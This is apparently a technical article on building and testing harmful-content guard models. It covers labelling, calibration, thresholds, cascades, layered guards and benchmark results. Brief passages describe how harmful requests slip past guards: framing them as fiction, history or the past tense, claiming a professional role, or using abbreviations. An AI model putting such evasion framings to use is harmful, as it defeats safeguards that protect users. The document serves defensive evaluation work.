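People may disagree about how to label an edge case. For example, someone who writes "They'd all be better off without me" may be suicidal, or may be sulking after losing a football match. Three out of five annotators might label the message harmful because they read it as a sign of self-harm, while the other two label it safe.

If the dataset keeps only the majority vote, this message is labelled "harmful", the same as an explicit suicide plan. Training pushes the guard's score towards 1 for both messages, and the data doesn't show that two people disagreed about this one.

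A soft label preserves the annotators' disagreement by replacing the label of 0 or 1 with the share of annotators who chose "harmful". The training penalty is otherwise the same as for GLiGuard's category scores. It is lowest when the guard's score equals that share, so if three of five annotators chose "harmful", the guard learns to score the message at 0.6. With only five annotators the target is rough, since one changed vote would make it 0.4 or 0.8.

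Soft labels can also be used in testing. Hakimi and colleagues found that classifiers trained on about 25,000 GPT-5.2 labels beat those trained on 3,800 human labels. They repeated the comparison with soft labels for the test comments, including a version that accounted for each annotator's reliability, and the classifiers trained on GPT-5.2 labels still did better.

#### Severity levels

A severity scale measures how harmful something is. Yin and colleagues rate chatbot replies from 0 (safe) to 4, with a separate rubric for each of 11 topics. On self-harm, level 1 includes statistics and first-aid advice, and level 2 includes non-graphic accounts of personal experience. Level 3 covers wishes to self-harm and usable instructions for acts other than suicide, and level 4 covers instructions for suicide and content that promotes it.

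Under this rubric, annotators would instead disagree about whether the example message is a non-graphic account of how someone feels (level 2) or a wish (level 3). If they settle on level 2, the guard learns that the message is less serious than an explicit plan but still harmful.

The levels also show where guards fail. On 988 test replies labelled by severity, the detection rates were:

| Guard | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
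|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 10.2% | 46.4% | 77.3% | 75.3% |
| WildGuard | 6.5% | 50.0% | 86.0% | 83.4% |
| GPT-4o, prompted as a judge | 21.1% | 68.5% | 93.4% | 93.3% |
| BingoGuard | 19.3% | 75.2% | 95.2% | 96.7% |

We can learn little from the level 1 results, because many policies treat such content as safe. When Yin and colleagues trained their guard to flag it, the guard did better on their own test but worse on other benchmarks, so they left level 1 content out of the final training data for safe-or-unsafe decisions. The level 2 results are more worrying, since even the best guard missed about a quarter of those replies.

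Teaching a guard to predict severity doesn't seem to help it find more harm. The BingoGuard paper's abstract says it does, but removing the severity task changed average F1 on public tests from 84.1% to 84.5%, and the detection rate on the paper's own test from 79.2% to 78.9%. Predicting severity is still useful for deciding what to do with a flagged reply, because the probability a guard assigns to "unsafe" is a poor substitute. For Llama Guard 3 and BingoGuard, that probability averaged above 0.9 on harmful replies at every severity level.

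#### A label for uncertain cases

In *Aegis2.0*, Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues (2025) gave their annotators at Nvidia a "Needs Caution" label for text that was ambiguous or lacked context. The example message fits that description well. If most annotators chose the label, the dataset would record their doubt, and each builder could decide how its guard should treat such messages. A mental health service might train its guard to treat them as unsafe, while a games company might treat them as safe.

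Ghosh and colleagues counted "Needs Caution" as safe in all their reported experiments. A guard trained this way would learn to pass the example message just as it passes a question about the weather, even though the dataset records the annotators' uncertainty.

### How Qwen3Guard's "controversial" class works

Few of Qwen3Guard's original training examples had its third label, "controversial", so the Qwen team created more by comparing a strict model with a lenient one:

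1. They split the training data into two halves, A and B.
2. On half A, they trained two models with different proportions of safe and unsafe examples, so that one became strict and the other lenient. They used a validation set to choose the proportions.
3. Both models labelled half B. If they agreed, the example got that label. If one said "safe" and the other "unsafe", it became "controversial".
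4. The team then swapped the halves, training on B and labelling A.
5. Finally, they split the data again and used a larger model, Qwen3-32B, to help correct the labels in each half after training on the other.

This works because the mix of examples affects how cautious a model becomes. In an early experiment, the team doubled the proportion of safe examples, and the model began to pass some borderline cases that it had previously flagged. The lenient model should therefore be the one with extra safe examples. (The technical report's description of the two models says the opposite, probably by mistake.)

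The strict model would probably label the example message "unsafe" and the lenient one "safe", so the message's final label would be "controversial". The finished guard would learn to give that label, and the operator would choose whether to treat controversial content as unsafe (strict mode) or safe (loose mode).

A message gets this label when the two models disagree about it, whether or not people would find it controversial. The models may disagree because the case is debatable, because they learned a rare subtype badly, or because a label in the training data was wrong. If both models classify a veiled threat as safe, it is labeled "safe" even if people would disagree about it.

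The team also trained a four-billion-parameter guard without the third class. F1 on tests of prompts, in percent, was:

| Test | Without the class | With it, strict mode | With it, loose mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat | 71.1 | 66.2 | 80.9 |
| OpenAI moderation set | 70.2 | 67.9 | 80.2 |
| Aegis | 86.1 | 90.9 | 75.3 |
| Aegis 2.0 | 86.6 | 86.0 | 81.3 |
| WildGuard's test | 87.7 | 88.5 | 84.5 |

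On ToxicChat, the class raises the score by almost ten points in loose mode and lowers it by five in strict mode. On Aegis, it helps in strict mode and hurts in loose mode. The benefit therefore depends on the operator choosing the mode that fits the policy, and the averages in the technical report use the better mode for every test. An operator would need a sample of locally labelled messages to choose the mode.

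### What extra edge cases can distort

#### Scores that overstate the risk

Adding rare harms to the training data makes them look more common than they are, and the guard's scores rise accordingly. Suppose a harm's prevalence is π in real traffic and π′ in the training data. If the builder changes only how often the harm appears, then:

odds in training = true odds × [π′ / (1 − π′)] / [π / (1 − π)]

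In the samples that Markov and colleagues collected, active learning raised the share of self-harm messages from 0.09% to 1.85%, which multiplies the odds by about 21. A model trained on those samples would give a message with a 5% chance of being about self-harm a score of about 52%. Active learning also changes which kinds of message appear, so the actual distortion varies by message. The operator needs to recalibrate the scores on ordinary traffic before reading them as probabilities.

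#### Synthetic text that is too tidy

Language models tend to write requests that are cleaner, more grammatical and more explicit than those of real users. Adding even a few real prompts to the training data can matter. Only 1,888 of WildGuard's 86,759 training examples, about 2%, came from recorded conversations with chatbots. When Rao and colleagues left these out, F1 on ToxicChat, which also consists of real prompts, fell by 10.3 points.

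HaloGuard 1.0 gives the language model a real prompt to imitate for each synthetic request, to try to make the requests more realistic. It also reports that the model tends to write longer texts than requested, so it adjusts the requested lengths and protects very short, fragmentary prompts. A builder can't check whether such measures work by testing on more synthetic text, because that text may reflect the same generator's tendencies.

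#### Wrong labels near the boundary

Collecting more edge cases also produces more doubtful labels. Suppose 95% of annotators would call a message harmful. A majority vote of three annotators will label it safe less than 1% of the time. If only 60% would call it harmful, the vote will label it safe about 35% of the time. If a guard's training data contains many messages that divide annotators this way, nearly identical ones will have opposite labels.

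The comments Hakimi and colleagues studied follow this pattern. Pairs of annotators agreed on over 90% of comments about clear-cut topics, but only 56% to 69% on contested ones. The wording of the task also affected the labels. GPT-5.2 labelled 7,847 comments as hostile when asked a single question, but 5,651 when asked separately whether a comment referred to immigrants or immigration policy and whether it portrayed the groups negatively.

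Some wrong labels come from the way a dataset is built. Annotators for Aegis 2.0 labelled whole conversations, so a refusal of a harmful request could end up labelled "unsafe". A guard trained on those labels scored an F1 of 0.51 on WildGuard's test of replies. When it was trained on reply labels from a panel of three language models, its F1 was above 0.75.

To find labelling mistakes, Markov and colleagues split their data in half, trained a model on each half and used it to score the other. They flagged examples where the model disagreed with the label and audited a random portion of them. If more than 30% of the audited labels were wrong, people relabelled all the flagged examples. The Shieldstral developers instead deleted examples whose labels conflicted with a language model's judgement. This removes mistakes, but it can also remove examples of subtle harm that the language model fails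 to recognise. Having people relabel the examples keeps them in the data but takes more work.

#### Recall lost to look-alikes

Each harmless example that contains a dangerous word weakens the guard's association between that word and harm. This reduces false alarms, but the guard may then miss harmful messages that contain few other warning signs. People can also make harmful requests resemble the harmless examples, for instance by claiming to be a fire investigator. HaloGuard 1.0's generator therefore has instructions to reject supposedly harmless examples that are just harmful requests presented as fiction or history, or put in the past tense. Training on those examples would teach the guard to accept harmful requests presented in these ways.

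The Qwen team's experiment shows that a larger share of safe examples can make a guard pass borderline content, although it didn't test look-alikes. Some of these misses may come from a general drop in scores, which the operator can offset by lowering the threshold. To check whether look-alikes cause misses that a lower threshold can't fix, a builder can train the guard with and without them, set both versions to the same false-alarm rate and compare their recall on harmful messages kept out of training. If the version trained with look-alikes still misses more, the look-alikes have made it worse at separating harmful messages from harmless ones.

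## Setting thresholds and deciding what goes to a second check

The operator has to set a threshold to turn a score, such as 0.3 for self-harm, into a decision. A lower threshold catches more harm but raises more false alarms, so the operator has to decide how many extra false alarms to accept to prevent one miss. The operator can set the threshold anywhere on a numerical score, while Qwen3Guard's strict and loose modes offer only two settings.

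Each category needs its own threshold, partly because some misses are more serious than others. A missed suicide threat can lead to a death, while a missed swear word does little harm. The chance that a message with a given score is harmful can also differ between categories. If 40% of the messages that score 0.3 for self-harm are harmful, but only 5% of those that score 0.3 for harassment are, a single threshold won't suit both categories even if their misses are equally serious.

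*SafeChat* (Pereira, 2025) describes how the delivery company DoorDash first tried an image service that returned only broad categories and raised too many false alarms. The company then chose a model that scored many narrower categories, and adjusted the thresholds for different types of content over several rounds of manual review. Pereira reports fewer false alarms and fewer misses but gives no figures, and some of the improvement may have come from the new model rather than the adjusted thresholds.

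### From costs to a threshold

Suppose a message has probability p of being harmful. Let C_alarm be the cost of flagging a harmless message and C_miss the cost of passing a harmful one. The expected costs are:

cost of flagging = (1 − p) × C_alarm

cost of passing = p × C_miss

Flagging is cheaper when (1 − p) × C_alarm is less than p × C_miss. Solving for p gives the rule:

flag when p > C_alarm / (C_alarm + C_miss)

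If a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 1 / (1 + 99), or 1%. If it is nine times as bad, the threshold is 10%, and if the two errors are equally bad, it is 50%.

If 1 message in 1,000 is harmful, a message at a 1% threshold is ten times more likely than average to be harmful, so the threshold is not as low as it may sound. The rule has no separate term for prevalence because p already accounts for it.

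The hard part of setting a threshold is estimating the costs of human review and undetected errors. *LLM Performance Predictors* (Bachar, Levi and colleagues, 2026) bases the cost of a review on the reviewer's time and the cost of an undetected error on the revenue lost when customers leave. An operator who counts only lost revenue ignores the harm to the person who receives a threat, and will set the threshold too high.

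### When a score isn't a probability

The rule works only if p is a real probability, which requires the guard to be calibrated. For example, about 80% of the messages a calibrated guard scores at 0.8 are harmful.

Suppose a guard gives each of 10,000 messages a 0.2% chance of being harmful, but 2% of them are harmful. With a threshold of 1%, the operator passes them all and misses 200 harmful messages. If a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, those misses are as bad as 19,800 false alarms. Flagging all the messages would have caused only 9,800 false alarms.

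The usual measure of this problem is expected calibration error (ECE). The tester sorts the guard's decisions into bins by confidence, which is the probability the guard gives to its own verdict. (A harm score of 0.02 means 98% confidence in "safe".) In each bin, the tester compares average confidence with the share of correct decisions:

ECE = Σ (share of decisions in the bin × |share correct − average confidence|)

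If a guard's average confidence in one bin is 95% but its accuracy there is only 80%, that bin contributes a gap of 15 percentage points, weighted by the bin's size.

*On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) reports the expected calibration error (ECE) of nine guards on 12 test datasets. The lowest average for prompts was 14.4%, from WildGuard, and the lowest for responses was 11.4%. The guards were usually overconfident. Calibration varied greatly between datasets. WildGuard's ECE was 4.4% on one set of prompts and 33.8% on OpenAI's moderation set, so an operator can't assume that a guard's published ECE applies to their own traffic.

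A low expected calibration error (ECE) doesn't show that a 1% threshold is safe. With ten equal bins, every message scored between 0 and 10% falls into the same bin, so a guard could be badly wrong about which of those messages have a 1% chance of being harmful. A guard that gave every message the same score, equal to the share of messages that are harmful, would also have an ECE of zero but couldn't tell harmful messages from harmless ones.

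A common correction is temperature scaling. The operator converts the probability into a raw score z = log(p / (1 − p)), divides it by a number T and converts it back:

corrected p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z/T))

In temperature scaling, the operator chooses the temperature T that best fits a set of labelled messages. With T = 6.2, a score of 99.9% becomes about 75%. Scores move towards 50% but stay in the same order, so a threshold of 50% still gives the same decisions, while a threshold of 1% can give very different ones. Liu and colleagues found temperature scaling more useful for responses. For prompts, they had more success with contextual calibration, which corrects for the score a guard gives to an empty message and needs no labelled data.

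An operator with enough labelled messages can also set a threshold without using the probabilities. They can try many thresholds on a sample that resembles live traffic, count the errors at each one and choose the one whose errors do the least total harm. This requires only that harmful messages tend to score higher than harmless ones.

### Safety-Flag: guards and general-purpose models on the same items

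*Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) compared four guard models with six general-purpose models on about 1,400 items, roughly half of them harmful. The items come from seven existing datasets, with 198 to 200 from each, and include ordinary requests, harmless prompts that look dangerous, offensive dialogue and implicit hate.

Hu converted each dataset's labels to "flag" or "do not flag". As a check, two language models relabelled 150 items, and their labels largely matched the converted ones (Cohen's kappa was 0.89 and 0.87). Agreement was weaker on items from Aegis, at 0.68 and 0.61, so some of the apparent errors there may come from disputable labels.

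The general-purpose models chose between option A, to flag the item, and option B, not to. The guards gave their usual verdicts. Hu left one dataset out of the comparison because it concerns everyday moral judgements, which the guards' policies don't cover. The averages over the other six are:

| Model | False-alarm rate | Miss rate | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard 7B | 13.1% | 10.9% | 9.2% |
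| Aegis 7B | 18.7% | 16.7% | 7.6% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 4.8% | 34.5% | 15.5% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 3.8% | 50.2% | 17.8% |
| Six general-purpose models, average | 32.9% | 18.2% | 20.5% |
| Qwen2.5 32B, general-purpose | 20% | 9% | 14% |
| OLMo 2 7B, general-purpose | 11% | 50% | 17% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, general-purpose | 82% | 9% | 35% |

(The last three rows are averages of Hu's published results for each dataset.)

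On average, the guards raised fewer false alarms than the general-purpose models and were better calibrated. But Llama 3.1 flagged almost everything, which greatly raised the general-purpose models' average false-alarm rate. Those models were also small and already old when tested. Two OpenAI models that Hu tested for reference had false-alarm rates below 10% on all seven datasets, though GPT-5.4 mini missed 19.4% of harmful items and GPT-4.1 mini missed 24.9%.

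Llama Guard 3 missed about a third of harmful items, and ShieldGemma missed half. Both had very low false-alarm rates, so an operator could probably lower their thresholds and catch more of the harms they cover. ShieldGemma's policy covers only four types of harm, which explains part of its miss rate, and a lower threshold may do little for harms it never learned to detect. WildGuard had the lowest miss rate of the four guards, but it and Aegis had each trained on data that overlapped with one of the datasets.

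Calibration is a poor guide to how much harmful content a model misses. Of the five models in Hu's main ranking, OLMo 2 had the lowest expected calibration error (ECE) when Hu pooled all the items, at 12.7%, but the highest miss rate. Temperature scaling cut the general-purpose models' ECE by a factor of 2.8 to 6 but changed none of their verdicts. The fitted temperatures come from data that is half harmful, so an operator would need to refit them on real traffic.

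Prompt wording can matter as much as a threshold. When Hu swapped the letters that stood for "flag" and "do not flag", the miss rate of Gemma 2 9B on WildGuard's prompts rose from 12% to 30%, while its false-alarm rate fell from 25% to 6%. An operator who uses a general-purpose model as a judge should set the threshold again after any change to the prompt.

To choose between models, Hu calculates a cost from the prevalence π and the number of false alarms λ that one miss is worth:

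cost = (1 − π) × false-alarm rate + π × λ × miss rate

By this measure, Hu finds OLMo 2 the best choice when at most 5% of content is harmful, but the comparison leaves out the option of flagging nothing. At 5% prevalence, with misses and false alarms weighted equally, OLMo 2 scores 0.12 and passing every message scores 0.05 (lower is better). With Hu's error rates, either passing everything or using Qwen2.5 32B always scores better than OLMo 2, whatever the prevalence and weights. Before comparing guards on this measure, an operator should check that they beat having no guard.

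### Sending uncertain cases to a person

A guard can decide the cases where it is confident and abstain on the rest, sending them to a reviewer. According to Hu, the general-purpose models were 94% confident on average but 74% accurate. When reviewers took the half of the items each model was least confident about, the average error rate on the other half was 15%, compared with 26% on all items.

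The benefit depends on whether low confidence actually picks out the errors:

| Model | Error rate, nothing reviewed | Least confident 20% reviewed | Least confident half reviewed | Share of all errors in the reviewed half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 32B | 13.6% | 7.3% | 4.4% | 84% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 17.3% | 12.6% | 8.4% | 76% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 32.2% | 29.0% | 24.7% | 62% |

The last column is derived from Hu's error rates. Reviewers who read a random half of the items would see about 50% of the errors, so choosing items by OLMo 2's confidence is only slightly better than choosing them at random. Temperature scaling can't improve this, because it doesn't change the order of the items.

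Bachar and colleagues trained a second model to predict when a general-purpose model's moderation decision is wrong. The second model uses the first model's answer probabilities, its stated confidence, and whether it labeled the evidence or the policy as unclear. An operator can use that label to send cases with unclear evidence to senior reviewers and policy gaps to the policy's writers.

GPT-4o mini made 150 errors on OpenAI's moderation set. The published scores imply that the second model caught about 105 of them in 148 escalations to reviewers. A simpler rule, based on the gap in probability between the two most likely answers, caught about 117 but needed 331 escalations. The second model therefore saved a lot of reviewing time, but it missed about 45 errors.

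However, the reported cost savings are too large. Bachar and colleagues put the cost at $38, compared with $127 for trusting every decision. Their formula leaves out the cost of each error that reviewers catch and then subtracts that cost again, so a perfect system would have a negative total cost. If we count each error once, the saving is less than 10%, because they assume a review costs 64% as much as an error. Where a miss costs 100 times as much as a review, even a 1% chance of a miss justifies a review.

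### DoorDash's cascade

People can't review half of a busy platform's messages, so many operators use a cascade, in which a cheap model decides the clear cases and passes the rest to a stronger model or a person. DoorDash checks chat messages between customers and couriers this way. In a 2026 talk, Pereira said the company handles over 4 million messages a day and that a large language model, which takes 2 to 10 seconds to answer, is too slow and expensive to check every message.

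DoorDash's first version had three layers. A free moderation service with a very low threshold cleared about 90% of messages, a fast language model checked the rest, and a more precise model rechecked any that still looked unsafe. After several months, the company used about 10 million results to train its own small classifier, which replaced the first two layers.

The classifier now gives each message an "unsafe" score between 0 and 1. If the score is 0.5 or lower, DoorDash delivers the message. If it is higher, the precise language model scores the message for profanity, threats and sexual content, and DoorDash decides how to respond. It may censor a swear word, block an insult, or cancel the order after a serious threat.

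The two accounts differ on how many messages reach the second layer. Pereira's 2025 article says the classifier handles 99.8% of messages alone, which would leave about 8,000 a day for the language model. In the talk, she said only that less than 10% go to the second layer, which could mean up to 400,000 a day. She also reports that incidents fell by about half after the launch. This is good evidence that the system helps, but it doesn't show what share of harmful messages the system misses.

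### A confident miss goes no further

The second layer can only correct a miss if the message is sent to it. DoorDash's classifier gave low scores to abusive messages that used abbreviations, so they went straight to the recipient without being checked by the language model, which might have interpreted the abbreviations correctly. The company learned about the problem from people who handled safety complaints, then retrained the classifier with more examples.

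TikTok's system for videos has the same weakness. In *Filter-And-Refine*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025) describe a first stage that compares new videos with a bank of known high-risk ones and drops 97.5% of traffic, which reduces computation to 1.5% of what the larger model would need to check everything. But they tested the larger model on 50,000 videos sampled from those the first stage had selected, so the test excludes any harmful videos the first stage dropped. They acknowledge that the first stage could miss some. A new kind of harm seems especially likely to get through, because it may not resemble any video in the bank.

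A test of the first stage has to include the items it rejects. *WebOverlay* (2026) does this for a different task, finding pop-ups and banners that cover web pages. When a lightweight detector passed 88.6% of all pages on, it kept 95% of the pages with overlays. When it passed 46.7% on, it kept only 69%. No second stage could raise the system's recall above those levels.

A guard's uncertainty is also a weak guide to which messages need a stronger guard. *SafeRoute* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2025) paired the one-billion-parameter version of Llama Guard 3 with the eight-billion-parameter version. One rule it tested sent a message to the larger guard whenever the smaller one gave it a harm probability between about 11% and 89%. Over six datasets, this rule averaged an F1 of only 0.35 at picking out the messages that the small guard got wrong and the large one got right.

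Lee and colleagues then trained a router to recognise those messages from the small guard's internal representation of the text. The router scored 0.50, which is better but still means it makes many wrong choices. It can send a message to the larger guard even when the small one is confident.

*CorrectGuard* (2026) describes another remedy, a separate model that predicts whether a guard's verdict is wrong. The best version improved the accuracy of all three guards tested, on kinds of data it hadn't seen before. The gains were smaller for the stronger guards, and some of the versions that used less compute made accuracy worse. To find confident misses, an operator would have to run this model on messages the guard had passed, which would use up some of the compute a cascade saves.

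### When two guards miss the same messages

An operator can instead run two guards on every message and flag it if either one objects. A harmful message then gets through only if both guards miss it:

joint miss rate = first guard's miss rate × share of those misses that the second guard also misses

Suppose each of two guards misses 10% of harmful messages. Out of 1,000 harmful messages, the first guard misses 100. If the second guard's errors are independent of the first's, it misses 10 of those 100, so the joint miss rate is 1%. If their errors are correlated and the second guard misses 50 of those 100, the joint miss rate is 5%.

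Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give an equivalent formula that uses the correlation ρ between the two guards' misses. With m₁ and m₂ as their miss rates:

joint miss rate = m₁m₂ + ρ√(m₁(1 − m₁)m₂(1 − m₂))

| Share of the first guard's misses that the second also misses | Correlation | Joint miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0 | 1% |
| 50% | 0.44 | 5% |
| 100% | 1 | 10% |

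A second guard that misses more harmful messages overall can still be the better choice if it catches more of what the first guard misses. Suppose the first guard misses 10% of harmful messages. If the second misses 20% overall and also 20% of the first guard's misses, the two together miss 2%. If it instead misses only 10% overall but half of the first guard's misses, they miss 5%.

Guards are likely to miss the same harmful messages if they have the same underlying model, training data or labelling mistakes. Some messages, such as a threat that depends on an earlier conversation, are also hard for any guard.

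Lee and colleagues' results suggest how much the errors of two real guards overlap. On WildGuard's test of responses, the small Llama Guard 3 had an F1 of 0.67 and the large one 0.71. The large guard was right and the small one wrong on only 5.27% of the items. A perfect router, which picks the correct verdict whenever either guard gives one, would have reached an F1 of 0.81. The remaining errors were on items that both guards got wrong. These guards belong to the same family, so two unrelated ones might share fewer errors.

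In the same results, the large guard alone did not match the perfect router, so it must have been wrong on some items that the small guard judged correctly. Replacing a small guard with a larger one can therefore introduce new misses while removing old ones.

Flagging a message when either guard marks it as harmful also adds false alarms, as it does with parallel detectors for different harms, and the total can be hard to predict. Alotaibi and Ahmed combined seven safeguards around a chatbot. From separate tests, they estimated that the system would refuse 60% of a set of harmless requests, but it refused 83% when they tested it as a whole.

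## Testing detection category by category

Once an operator has set a guard's thresholds, they need to find out which harms it still misses. A single recall figure is a poor guide to this. In one 2026 test, OpenAI's moderation service had an average recall of 74% over all categories, but it flagged 95% of the requests involving physical harm and only 38% of those involving scams and other manipulation.

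### How to run the test

The tester starts by comparing the benchmark's categories with the guard's policy, because the two lists rarely match. A benchmark category called "harmful manipulation" might include fraud, phishing and misinformation. Llama Guard 4's policy names financial crimes and elections but has no general category for misinformation, so it covers only part of the benchmark category. If a policy clearly doesn't cover a set of items, the tester can leave the set out, as Hu did in Safety-Flag with a dataset on everyday morals. The tester can instead relabel every item using a single list of categories, as Mo and colleagues did for GuardZoo.

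Next, the tester runs each guard in the format its developers designed it for. *SafeAtlas-VL* (2026) reads each guard's answer in its native format, applies that guard's rule for turning the answer into a decision, and leaves a blank where a result isn't comparable. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency*, made in partnership with Nvidia, prints the full prompt for each guard that needs one. Some guards need the tester to supply a policy. Artificial Analysis wrote one for gpt-oss-safeguard that exempts news, fiction and education, and a stricter policy would probably have produced more flags.

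Mistakes in reading a guard's answers can affect its measured detection rate by more than the differences between guards. *BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026) compared two runs of the same systems about six months apart. One guard, ThinkGuard, detected nine percentage points more of the harmful requests in the later run, which the researchers attribute to a change in how their software read its answers.

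The tester also has to decide how to count missing answers. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, a general-purpose model, gave no usable verdict on about 20% of the requests in BELLS-O, mostly because it refused to respond. Waibl and colleagues left those requests out and got a recall of 62%. If all the omitted requests were harmful, counting every missing answer as a miss would give a recall of about 46%, while counting refusals as flags would give about 67%.

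The tester then calculates recall separately for each category. An operator who only blocks or passes content can count any flag as a detection, even if the guard assigns the wrong category. An operator who sends content to different teams depending on the harm should count only flags with the right category.

To measure false alarms for a category, the tester needs harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. For self-harm, these could be questions about grief, medication or how to support a suicidal friend. Artificial Analysis included XSTest partly to measure false alarms, because 250 of XSTest's 450 prompts are harmless but contain words common in unsafe requests. As *Omni-UBench* (2026) warns, a guard can get a high safety score by flagging indiscriminately.

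The tester then reads the misses, or a random sample of them if there are many. The benchmark's label may be wrong, or the software may have misread the guard's answer. If neither happened, the tester checks whether the guard's policy covers the harm.

### BELLS-O's results by category

BELLS-O covers 33 systems from 17 developers, and Waibl and colleagues report results for 24 of them on ordinary user requests. This part of the benchmark has 100 harmful requests in each of 11 categories, plus 300 harmless ones. For most categories, the researchers wrote 30 of the requests, took 40 from existing datasets and generated 30 with a language model. Two of the researchers approved every item. The team kept only clearly harmful and clearly harmless requests, so most guards would probably do worse on borderline content.

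Qwen3Guard with eight billion parameters came first. In strict mode, which counts "controversial" as harmful, it detected 94.9% of the harmful requests and flagged none of the harmless ones. In loose mode it would have detected 82.3%. The table shows recall by category, in percent, for five of the systems and the average of all 24:

| Category | Qwen3Guard 8B, strict | Nemotron Safety Guard v3 | OpenAI moderation | Llama Guard 4 | GPT-5.2, as judge | Average of 24 |
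|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 85 | 83 | 76 | 42 | 64 | 73 |
| Harmful manipulation | 93 | 61 | 38 | 50 | 95 | 74 |
| Privacy | 93 | 92 | 46 | 69 | 93 | 76 |
| Cyberattacks | 99 | 94 | 90 | 86 | 100 | 86 |
| Physical harm | 98 | 97 | 95 | 87 | 96 | 90 |
| Sexual content | 100 | 99 | 68 | 80 | 93 | 87 |
| Integrity and quality | 88 | 62 | 47 | 47 | 82 | 66 |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats | 100 | 98 | 88 | 77 | 99 | 91 |
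| Other illegal activities | 98 | 93 | 84 | 84 | 98 | 87 |
| Self-harm | 91 | 89 | 87 | 64 | 67 | 78 |
| Harm to minors | 99 | 96 | 95 | 87 | 97 | 91 |
| All harmful requests | 94.9 | 87.6 | 74.1 | 70.4 | 89.5 | 81.6 |
| False-alarm rate | 0.0 | 0.1 | 2.3 | 2.0 | 0.3 | 1.4 |

With 100 requests per category, many of these figures could be off by about nine points either way. Llama Guard 4's scores range from 42% on hate speech to 87% on physical harm and harm to minors, a gap far too wide to be due to chance. The lowest average is for "integrity and quality", which includes plagiarism, fake credentials and spam. Many operators wouldn't want a safety guard to block a student's request for an essay, so a low score there may not matter to them.

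BELLS-O gives only one false-alarm rate per system. Its harmless requests are everyday, unambiguous, and on varied subjects, so they can't show whether, for instance, Qwen3Guard achieves its 91% on self-harm by flagging most questions about suicide.

Waibl and colleagues also tested how well the systems judge chatbot replies, using 1,300 pairs of requests and replies. Recall improved a lot in some weak categories, reaching 89% for Llama Guard 4 on self-harm and 72% for OpenAI on privacy. But OpenAI's recall on harmful manipulation was only 32%, so checking replies as well as requests may not make up for that gap.

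### Comparison with general-purpose models

The best guards detected about as many harmful requests as the best general-purpose models. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b detected 93.5% of them with a false-alarm rate of 0.3%, and did not differ significantly from Qwen3Guard in paired statistical tests. The general-purpose models date from 2025 and early 2026, so newer ones may do better.

The median guard was about five times as fast as the median general-purpose model. Qwen3Guard took 0.19 seconds per request, compared with 0.72 for gpt-oss-120b and 1.04 for GPT-5.2. Part of this difference arises because many of the guards ran on the researchers' own hardware, so their times exclude network delays. Among systems reached over the internet, guards were about three times as fast. Cost depended mostly on how the researchers ran a system. Qwen3Guard cost about 13 cents per 1,000 requests when it processed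 them one at a time and less than half a cent in large batches.

General-purpose models have weak categories too. GPT-5.2 missed about a third of the hate speech and self-harm requests, and Claude Haiku 4.5 missed 62% of the self-harm requests. The prompt may be partly responsible, since Waibl and colleagues gave every general-purpose model the same short instruction without a list of harms. With longer instructions, Claude Sonnet 4.6's accuracy rose from 74.5% to 84.5%, while GPT-5.2's fell from 93.9% to 86.1% with one version and 89.8% with the other. An operator therefore has to test prompts on the model they plan to use.

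The median general-purpose model detected more disguised harmful requests than the median dedicated detector on three of four sets. General-purpose models also tended to raise fewer false alarms.

### A larger benchmark with much lower scores

*Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models* (Harsh, Sarmah and Pasquali, 2026) tested 14 open guard models on 79,331 items. The four-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard had the highest recall, catching 84% of harmful items. Llama Guard 4 missed 67% and gpt-oss-safeguard missed 75%. The abstract gives 75% as the highest miss rate, but MetaHateBERT, a small hate speech classifier, missed 84%.

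Seven guards appear in both studies, although the Qwen3Guard models differ in size. The false-alarm rates for the larger benchmark follow from its published recall and precision:

| Guard | Recall, BELLS-O | False alarms, BELLS-O | Recall, 14-guard benchmark | False alarms, 14-guard benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard (8B / 4B), strict | 94.9% | 0.0% | 84.0% | 46% |
| Granite Guardian 3.3 | 93.1% | 0.3% | 68.8% | 25% |
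| WildGuard | 92.5% | 0.3% | 73.8% | 33% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 20B | 89.0% | 0.0% | 24.9% | 7% |
| Nemotron Safety Guard v3 | 87.6% | 0.1% | 77.3% | 31% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 70.4% | 2.0% | 33.3% | 11% |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 18.3% | 0.0% | 45.5% | 12% |

Six of the seven guards caught a smaller share of the harmful items on the larger benchmark and had a higher false alarm rate. A different threshold can't explain this, because changing the threshold moves both rates in the same direction. The harmful and harmless items must be harder to tell apart in the larger benchmark, or more of its labels must be wrong.

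### Why the two studies disagree

#### The items

About 85% of the larger benchmark comes from RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of naturally occurring text. Harsh and colleagues labelled an item harmful if its highest toxicity score from the Perspective API was above 0.5. Moving this cut-off from 0.3 to 0.7 would change 78% of the RealToxicityPrompts items from harmful to harmless, so most of them are borderline by Perspective's measure. Waibl and colleagues excluded borderline items. With a cut-off of 0.7, Qwen3Guard's recall on the whole benchmark rises from 84% to 92%, close to its result on BELLS-O.

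With these labels, the benchmark also partly measures agreement with another classifier. EthicalEye, a small toxicity classifier, had the highest recall of all 14 guards on profanity (92%) and harassment (90%), but caught only 19% of violent content.

Some labels may describe text that the guards never saw. Harsh and colleagues say they evaluated only prompts, but each toxicity score is the average for a prompt and its continuation. *Safety Reconstructed* uses another source, BeaverTails, to test judgements of replies. If the guards saw only the prompts, some of their apparent misses could be correct verdicts on harmless text.

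The mix of sources also makes the category results hard to interpret. Threats had the lowest average recall (43%) and self-harm the highest (78%). But most of the threats come from RealToxicityPrompts, and all of the self-harm items come from BeaverTails, on which most of the guards did better. In BELLS-O, average recall on self-harm was also 78%, but six of the other ten categories had higher average recall.

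#### The mapping of labels

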